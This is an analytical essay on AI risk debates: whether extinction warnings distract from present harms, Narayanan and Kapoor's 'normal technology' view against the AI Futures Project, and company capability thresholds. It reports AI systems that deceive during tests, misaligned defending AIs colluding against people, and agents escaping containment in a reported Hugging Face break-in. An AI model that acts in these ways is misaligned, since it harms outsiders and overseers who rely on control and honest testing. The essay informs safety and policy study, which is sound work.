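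Jecker and colleagues are especially critical of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its main proponents, compares it to the campaigns of abolitionists and early feminists who died before their causes succeeded. Jecker and colleagues reply that those campaigners were fighting injustices of their own time. MacAskill also concedes that longtermism favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty, so people who accept the view do intend some competition for money. But a person can fear extinction within ten years without holding any theory about the far future, as Coxon and Hubinger apparently do.

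Other parts of the ethicists' case are weaker. They find it inconsistent to halt AI because it might cause extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, drug-resistant microbes or climate change. This argument depends on those dangers being at least as likely as AI to become existential, which they call plausible but do not try to demonstrate. They also cite a 2023 poll by the journal *Nature*, in which most of the 1,600 scientists named near-term worries such as fraud and entrenched bias. But the poll was about AI tools in science, so extinction was unlikely to come up.

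### What the distraction claim requires

Critics often claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. That October, Buolamwini argued that calling hypothetical existential harms more important diverts money and legislators' attention. A House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, however.

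*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into two causal claims. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the second is that these draw effort away from present harms. Both are open to doubt, since ChatGPT's release may have produced both the investment and the fear, and a bigger industry might attract more scrutiny of its present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from those harms. It also observes that companies talk a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

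"Distraction" can refer to public concern, news coverage, or money and lawmaking. Evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the others, because voters can worry about biased policing while their legislature spends the year on superintelligence.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each person was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic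 but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. A dash means the article gives no result.

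| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

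The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance. Study 3, which was larger, repeated the question, and its estimate was slightly positive. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for that estimate, so a small distracting effect remains possible, but a drop as large as Study 2's looks unlikely.

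In all four groups of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet they gave the two about the same score for impact. This would be odd if they were all picturing human extinction, so perhaps some were not.

The experiments are a limited test of distraction because they measured the effect of a few headlines, while people in September 2026 saw warnings of extinction for weeks. Participants could also rate every risk ten out of ten, without having to choose between them. The surveys included questions closer to a choice, such as ranking the risks or signing a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published test of distraction on the ratings. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"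 reduce attention to present ones.

Google searches are a rougher measure of attention, but they show what people look up without a researcher prompting them. After the open letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023, searches for "AI ethics" averaged one standard deviation higher than in the months after ChatGPT's release, and searches for "algorithmic bias" half a standard deviation higher. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by half a standard deviation. General interest in AI was also rising, which could explain the increases.

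A regression on searches since January 2022, meant to control for that general interest, gives small and mixed results. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, while those for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. These estimates rely on the assumption that no other event affected both kinds of search, which seems unlikely for 2023. "Copyright" is also a poor measure, since most people who search for it are not thinking about AI. On Twitter, several prominent critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers faster during and after that spring. Journalists who wanted a reply to the warnings may have given the critics a larger audience.

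Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to displace concern about other harms from AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, tested messages and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. People who say they worry about AI rarely rank it as their top concern, and in Gallup polls only about half a percent of respondents name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue.

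### News coverage

Jecker and colleagues think that extinction makes headlines too easily. They also criticize reporters who invite predictions of disaster, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. Allaham and colleagues provide data on press coverage. They gathered English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o to extract and sort the negative effects of AI that each article described. The resulting set had 16,312 articles from 27 countries, and an article could count under more than one category.

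| Category of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual imagery and violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13% of these articles, nearly twice the share for extinction and loss of control together, so existential risk did not dominate the coverage. But the societal category includes predictions of future unemployment, so the table does not compare present harms with future ones. The researchers also checked 1,060 of the extracted effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. Finally, counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight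 as a paragraph in the business section.

The events of 2026 suggest that prominence matters. That summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a documented failure with independent reports on how it happened, received a few headlines. Coxon's resignation in September received far more coverage. Extinction can therefore account for a small share of articles over three years and still dominate the news for a few weeks.

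It is harder to tell whether the resignation displaced other coverage. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, so editors might have given it little space even without the resignation. The break-in is also closer to what safety researchers fear than to what Gebru and Buolamwini usually write about. The comparison supports the claim that a prediction of extinction can draw more coverage than a documented incident. It doesn't show that newspapers would otherwise have written about Angela Lipps, who filed her lawsuit a week after Coxon resigned.

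### Money and legislation

Critics worry most about how extinction warnings affect budgets and laws, where the evidence is thinnest. Survey experiments can show how a headline changes an individual's opinions, but not how a legislature uses its limited time for debate or how a foundation divides its limited money. Officials may also respond more to lobbyists, donors or a few prominent scientists than to public opinion. Extinction warnings could therefore change the agenda even if voters stayed just as concerned about bias.

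*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the side concerned with existential risk, takes Hoes and Gilardi's result to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, more cautiously reads the same experiments as counting against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

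Grant records from 2023 show little sign of a sudden loss of funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they did not say over what period.

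However, foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may reflect earlier priorities. The figures also omit donations to research on existential risk. If those grew tenfold while grants for present harms rose only slightly, a critic could fairly say that the warnings had changed the balance of funding.

The record on lawmaking is mixed as well. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But introducing a bill is easy, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act addresses the concerns of both sides, with separate rules for high-risk uses and for the most capable models.

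The clearest case of existential risk crowding out documented harms is the summit on AI safety that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that other international bodies and national governments were already handling issues such as bias. This division of labour is reasonable if they are, but a critic could answer that a summit of world leaders has more influence than an existing committee.

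This evidence doesn't settle whether extinction warnings reduced spending or legislation on present harms. It comes mostly from the months after spring 2023, too early to show slow changes in funding and well before the much larger wave of warnings in 2026. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) still argues that speculation about AI's worst possible outcomes hinders the regulation of current harms, and calls for more attention to how institutions use AI. Testing the effect on legislation would require comparing hearings, staff time and enforcement budgets before and after a burst of warnings, and separating the effect of the warnings from that of the growth of AI itself.

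### Assessing a risk and the politics of risk

The two sides might still disagree even with better data. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) distinguish risk assessment from the politics of risk. Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The politics of risk concerns how choosing to discuss one danger over another affects who gains authority, whose interests come first, and which laws become easier to pass.

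They recommend assessing AI risks with the methods that companies already use. They chart extinction from runaway AI as very unlikely but extremely severe, and discrimination as almost certain but less severe, though they stress that these positions are only illustrations. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may not survive, and competent managers do both. Listing a risk does not commit an organisation to act on it, since the organisation can decide to tolerate it for now. Under this approach, a critic can accept that extinction is possible and still argue that regulators have too little time to work on it. People who fear extinction can reply with evidence about how scarce that time is.

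Some critics would reject a conversation about extinction alongside present harms. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the 2023 extinction statement regulatory interference and suggested it was meant to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. Bender said that people who warn of existential risk are not natural allies of those working on present harms. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the fixation on existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher suspect that, for critics like these, even charting extinction next to discrimination concedes too much.

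Separating the assessment of risks from the politics around them helps clarify which claims a piece of evidence can address. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have no bearing on Bryson's accusation, which concerns the signatories' motives and the timing of a law. In practice, assessment and politics are harder to separate, because a company that will profit from a low estimate of a risk may also employ the people best placed to estimate it.

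Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance that even the most hostile critics will cooperate with the other side on a few policies, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. The two sides would not need to agree on which risk is worse. An auditor who checks a police department's face-matching software for errors and one who tests a new model for dangerous abilities both need a legal right to examine a company's product.

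## The case that AI amplifies existing risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, share many worries with the people who put documented harms first, including discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. They also take catastrophes seriously, and think AI could make biological attacks and crippling cyberattacks more likely, mainly by worsening weaknesses that societies have already neglected. They set out this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and have since developed it in a newsletter of the same name.

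Some readers misunderstand the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent and escape human control. In an essay after Jacob Coxon's resignation, they wrote that few people had considered a third possibility besides real danger and hype: the warnings of extinction could be sincere but wrong, and could also set back AI safety.

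### From method to product to adoption

Their argument starts with the four stages by which a technology comes to affect people. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, individuals try the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to make use of them. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example, a measure and an obstacle for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
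|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

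Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Similarly, electric power took decades to raise productivity because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

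In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, companies, users and governments have many chances to shape the results and less reason to worry about how fast the models improve.

Economic figures from 2026 fit this account. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts it, though he disagrees with its two proponents about safety. He writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5% and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. According to Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic came to use more than 250 AI models,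 mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. But national statistics describe the last stage of the chain, so a change that had begun in a few organisations would take time to appear in them.

### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users. A hospital holds long meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

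Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such surveys mix trivial uses with serious ones. Most doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but many may use it only to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Having access to a tool also doesn't mean using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

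The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Neither figure shows how often a doctor changed a treatment because of a chatbot, which would be a better measure of both benefit and risk.

The group has a stronger example in Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In 2025, after an update told it to avoid political correctness, Grok began to call itself "MechaHitler". The company withdrew it briefly, and millions of people went on using it after it returned. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system which takes instructions too literally would fail its early tests and never be used for important decisions. Grok did not control anything like a hospital or a power station, so the incident does not contradict their claim about important decisions, but the company apparently skipped the kind of test they were relying on.

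The AI Futures Project also thinks that average adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Slow adoption in hospitals would give little protection if a few powerful organisations adopted AI quickly.

### AI that automates AI research

AI companies matter most to the AI Futures Project because they could use their models to build better models. The group expects this to become a self-reinforcing loop between 2027 and 2035. A company that already understands AI can put a new model to work at once, without waiting for a regulator's permission or redesigning a factory. If the loop produced a superintelligence, the company could also use it to overcome outside obstacles, for example by influencing officials who stand in the way. Thompson describes the same worry and cites Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI would reach the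 threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. Drug trials need patients, and self-driving cars had to gain experience on real roads without killing people, which took more than two decades. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show was titled "Intelligence Isn't Power".

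The AI Futures Project objects that a teenager learns to drive in months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI learned little from each example, and a system that learned better would need fewer trials. That would shorten many delays, though a drug's side effects may still take years to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

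They also thought in 2025 that self-improvement was nowhere close. Kirgis and colleagues tested part of this claim in two case studies, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor published the findings in their newsletter under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two projects are a small sample, and we can learn little from them about how much faster researchers work when AI does the engineering and people choose the questions. Such help could speed up progress well before AI can run a laboratory.

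### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the dangers into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and wider social harms, and propose a defence for each. They hold the companies that build and deploy a system mainly responsible for preventing accidents. In many industries, customers avoid unsafe products, and safety rules can help where that isn't enough. Engineers also have well-tested techniques for controlling complex systems. A fail-safe makes a machine default to a harmless state when it breaks, and a circuit breaker stops it when a reading passes a set limit. Under "least privilege", each program gets only the access it needs.

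These methods help only if companies use them, and a company racing its competitors may not. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such races as an old problem. Steamboat operators and meatpackers competed at the expense of safety until regulation made unsafe practices costly. For AI, they propose regulation suited to each industry.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes its best case with self-driving cars. Uber, whose weak safety culture helped cause a fatal crash in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise, another aggressive company, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. The paper also gives a counterexample, social media. When a car hits someone, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still argue over whether recommendation algorithms harm users, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social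 media, so the self-driving example does not show that rules will usually arrive in time.

The two exclude military AI because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious omission. The American armed forces depend on civilian companies for advanced AI, so a government that fears falling behind China may hesitate to restrain those companies. Waymo's success offers little reassurance about such a race, because regulators can revoke Waymo's licence but have no similar power over a foreign army.

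### Misalignment and wider social harms

Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about misalignment. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, though the AI Futures Project disputes that label. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, they argue, its owner would shut it down and engineers would redesign it.

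A more capable system might behave well during tests and wait to misbehave until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem and note that testers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help. They would also strengthen computer networks and infrastructure, because a well-defended power grid is harder for both criminals and misaligned AI systems to attack.

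When companies and governments use AI in their own interests, they magnify existing social harms such as inequality, mass surveillance, weaker democracy and the decline of the free press. For example, people who get news from a chatbot click through to news sites far less often than people who use a search engine, so newspapers that were already struggling lose readers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend protecting the press and fair labour markets, strengthening social safety nets, and considering taxes on AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. They say that if AI is a normal technology, these harms become far more important than the catastrophic ones.

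### Phishing and defences outside the model

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have.

It can be hard to tell when a language model is being used for phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or other access. To break into a large company, an attacker might use one program to search social media for employees who have posted personal details, a language model to write each of them a friendly message, and another program to enter the company's accounts with any stolen passwords. Only the attacker's own code connects these steps. The model receives a request for a persuasive email, which can look the same whether it comes from a thief or a marketing department.

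A developer could make the model refuse all such requests, but honest marketers would lose a useful tool. The developer could also give the model more information about the user, such as their search history, so it could judge their intentions. That would violate the principle of least privilege and give thieves another store of private data to steal.

The most effective defences operate after the attacker has written the message. Email filters can catch it, browsers can block the fake website, operating systems can prevent unauthorised access, and employers can train staff to recognise the trick. These precautions were developed against human criminals, so they do not depend on knowing who or what wrote the email. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* also concludes that policy should focus on the effects of misuse, because skilled attackers can switch to unrestricted open models.

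AI still changes the scale of the problem. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, warns in *Machines of ruthless efficiency* that AI makes large-scale phishing cheaper than paying people to do it. Filters would then have to stop many more messages, each better tailored to its target.

Phishing is also a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because it happens constantly and most single attempts do limited damage, so defenders can learn from their failures. They can't refine a defence against engineered viruses through thousands of failures, because a single one could do far more damage.

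### Why attackers can move faster

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), their reply to Thompson. A hospital may need years to change how it works because it has to retrain staff and seek approval, but an attacker can start using AI without doing either.

Their case on misuse therefore depends on the *offence-defence balance*, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They think the balance usually favours defenders in cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, have been "superhuman" for years. Anyone can download them, including criminals, yet they became a core tool of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

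But defenders did not catch up automatically. When worms began to spread across the early internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. According to Lawfare, pressure from companies and policymakers led Microsoft to stop developing new Windows features for two months while it retrained 8,500 employees to write more secure software.

Flaws found with a better tool still have to be fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of a surge in attacks, and Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, predicted that the best-defended organisations would benefit while most others ran unrepaired software for years. He thought one large improvement in defence would no longer be enough, because attackers' tools would keep improving, but he hoped the next generation of AI defences would eventually restore a balance. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that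 one attack can work against many weak targets, while a defence has to work in each setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and do not think the transition will be smooth by default. The same capability can therefore favour defenders at a technology company but attackers at a rural hospital, so a single assessment of all cybersecurity would hide most of the danger.

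Events in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the dangers of both slow and hurried software repairs. Someone leaked a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, a day before the fix was ready. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought that many small sites might never recover and called it probably the worst day in cybersecurity history. He did not say that AI had found the flaw, so the episode is better evidence about slow repairs than about AI. In November, his *AI #195* reported a further rise in incidents. The organisations involved said that most were not attacks, and that AI had overloaded some systems while hurried repairs had crashed others.

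### Resilience or nonproliferation

Attackers can act quickly, so governments have to choose where to stop them. *Nonproliferation* means limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Resilience* is society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because it works wherever an attack comes from.

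Their cybersecurity plan includes using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws in software, not only in technology companies' products. For biosecurity, they focus on what a terrorist would need besides information, such as materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These steps would also make an attack harder for someone who didn't use AI.

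Thompson thinks AI may need stronger measures because some of its dangers are emergent, meaning they appear as models improve, and they surprise even the developers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks this justifies "extraordinary" regulation that stops companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Zuckerman is sympathetic to the normal-technology view but worries that the word "normal" implies that AI behaves in understandable ways, as older technologies do.

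Since Thompson did not define "extraordinary", Narayanan and Kapoor gave it three marks:

- *Precaution:* the government restricts an activity because of harm it expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm. This is more extraordinary when a less restrictive remedy exists.
- *Burden on others:* the restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse.
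- *Bypassing normal government:* officials rely on emergency declarations or executive orders and avoid the usual democratic process.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the harder it should be to justify. An emergency order banning open-weight models before any major attack would therefore need a very strong defence. Narayanan and Kapoor put voluntary tests before a model's release low on the scale, and they consider export controls on computer chips modest.

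The listed criteria do not separate resilience from nonproliferation as neatly as implied. Compulsory screening of synthetic biology orders is also precautionary and burdens suppliers who have attacked nobody. The narrowness of that burden and the already established danger of bioterrorism seem better reasons to prefer screening than the criteria themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that nonproliferation would work. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas many organisations know how to build capable AI models, and open-weight models follow the leading ones within months. To keep restrictions effective, governments would have to make them steadily harsher. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online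 banking and shopping.

Another objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. Someone could steal a model or find a cheaper way to train one, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then face the new danger all at once.

Emergent dangers complicate both strategies. Schools and hospitals cannot prepare specifically for an attack that nobody has imagined, though backups and early warnings would still help. A government also cannot ban a model for an ability that its tests have missed. Thompson's point may therefore be a better argument for longer testing and a slower release than for a permanent ban. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tests before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run.

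The AI Futures Project questions whether wider access would help governments respond. A government that wanted to cut off money to terrorists after an attack could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The group also says that most real proposals focus on large companies or agreements between countries and do not single out open-source developers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models might make a superintelligence harder to control.

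Governments rarely pay for resilience. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 such panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Companies that run energy, water and transport systems also put off investing in resilience, according to Idaho National Laboratory, because its value is almost impossible to measure until they need it.

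Narayanan and Kapoor use this record to explain why restrictions on AI companies look attractive. A president can order restrictions alone, while resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor still want to repair ordinary policymaking. The fairest version of their comparison is between the nonproliferation that governments can enforce and the resilience they will actually fund, which may be very little, judging by the evidence from pandemics.

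### Systems more capable than their defenders

Even well-funded defences might fail if AI systems became much more capable than the people and programs opposing them. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password will probably stop everyone else, but Mossad will find another way in. An organisation with an enemy like Mossad also has to make sure its own employees are not working for the other side, just as people defending against AI would have to make sure their own AI systems are aligned.

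The group accepts that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, because they give people time to find something better. But a defender who relies on AI to stop a misaligned system needs to know that the defending AI is aligned. If both are misaligned, they might cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve, and the offence-defence balance would no longer describe the danger.

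Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such a gap in ability. They think people working with AI will keep up with AI alone in most tasks, except those, like chess, where calculation speed is decisive. They therefore wrote in September 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit of AI's ability to be near the human level.

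The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a test of some of these claims, with systems well short of superintelligence. It began in a test at OpenAI, before any release to customers. The claim that harm arises at deployment fits the case only if an internal test counts as deployment, and then rules that apply when a product goes on sale would come too late. The incident also shows a weakness in the paperclip example, where an early test reveals bad behaviour before it can do much damage, because in this case the test itself harmed outsiders.

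One of the most experienced AI companies failed to contain its own agents less than a year after the two had suggested that control would not be especially difficult. Stricter isolation might have worked, though, so the break-in does not show that people cannot control such agents.

In later writing, Narayanan and Kapoor take cyber catastrophe more seriously than the word "normal" might suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that swarms of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor found the wording somewhat exaggerated but thought the possibility deserved study. They noted that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can pay. About five years earlier, Narayanan had taught Princeton undergraduates that a chain of failures could shut down essentially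 the whole internet for a long time. He apologised for including original research in an introductory course, explaining that security experts had given the subject almost no attention.

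## The case for judging danger capability by capability

The largest AI companies separately assess whether a model could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, whether it could break into well-defended computers on its own, and whether it could automate the research that produces better AI. The answers can differ for a single model, and the company is supposed to match its safeguards to each one.

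Two writers from outside the industry, who disclaim any expertise in AI, recommend the same approach in a Breakthrough Journal essay. They learned from years of arguing about nuclear power and climate change to examine the actual path to a catastrophe, and they found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They think it matters little whether an AI agent has a will of its own, because "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". They also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, since people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a weapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. Most safety researchers would call the first case misuse, and OpenAI assesses the two separately.

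### From a path to harm to a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the company's most capable released model, shows how the method works. For biology, OpenAI starts by tracing the path from a person's intention to an attack and looking for where that person would get stuck. It thinks a novice would mostly lack laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge people acquire by doing the work. An expert already has that skill and would more likely get stuck on inventing and designing a new pathogen.

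OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. Measuring these abilities directly would require running a weapons programme, so OpenAI uses written tests and picks a score on each that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. On three of the four High tests, that score is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, and on the fourth it is set by the experts' consensus answer.

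| Test for the High threshold | Indicative score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for Astra's refusals, since Astra may know the answers to questions it refuses. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra exceeds the indicative score only with this adjustment. OpenAI counts that test as passed, bringing the total to three out of four, and treats the model as High as a precaution. Astra passed none of the four tests for Critical. On one, which asked it to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function, it scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of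 0.60.

Because of the High verdict, OpenAI uses several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a fast program that flags conversations about biology, and has a second model judge the flagged ones. It can restrict or ban an account, and it gives vetted research organisations wider access. The company worries less about the model giving a single dangerous answer than about it giving sustained help, because it expects an attacker to need tailored advice at many steps. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

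Finally, OpenAI judges the risk that remains. Staff write an internal report on the safeguards, an advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This judgement is less exact than a test score.

### How the companies' frameworks differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they assess different things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to a copy of the company's announcement on the Longterm Wiki, for OpenAI to track a capability, its risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

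Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers somewhat different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
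|---|---|---|---|
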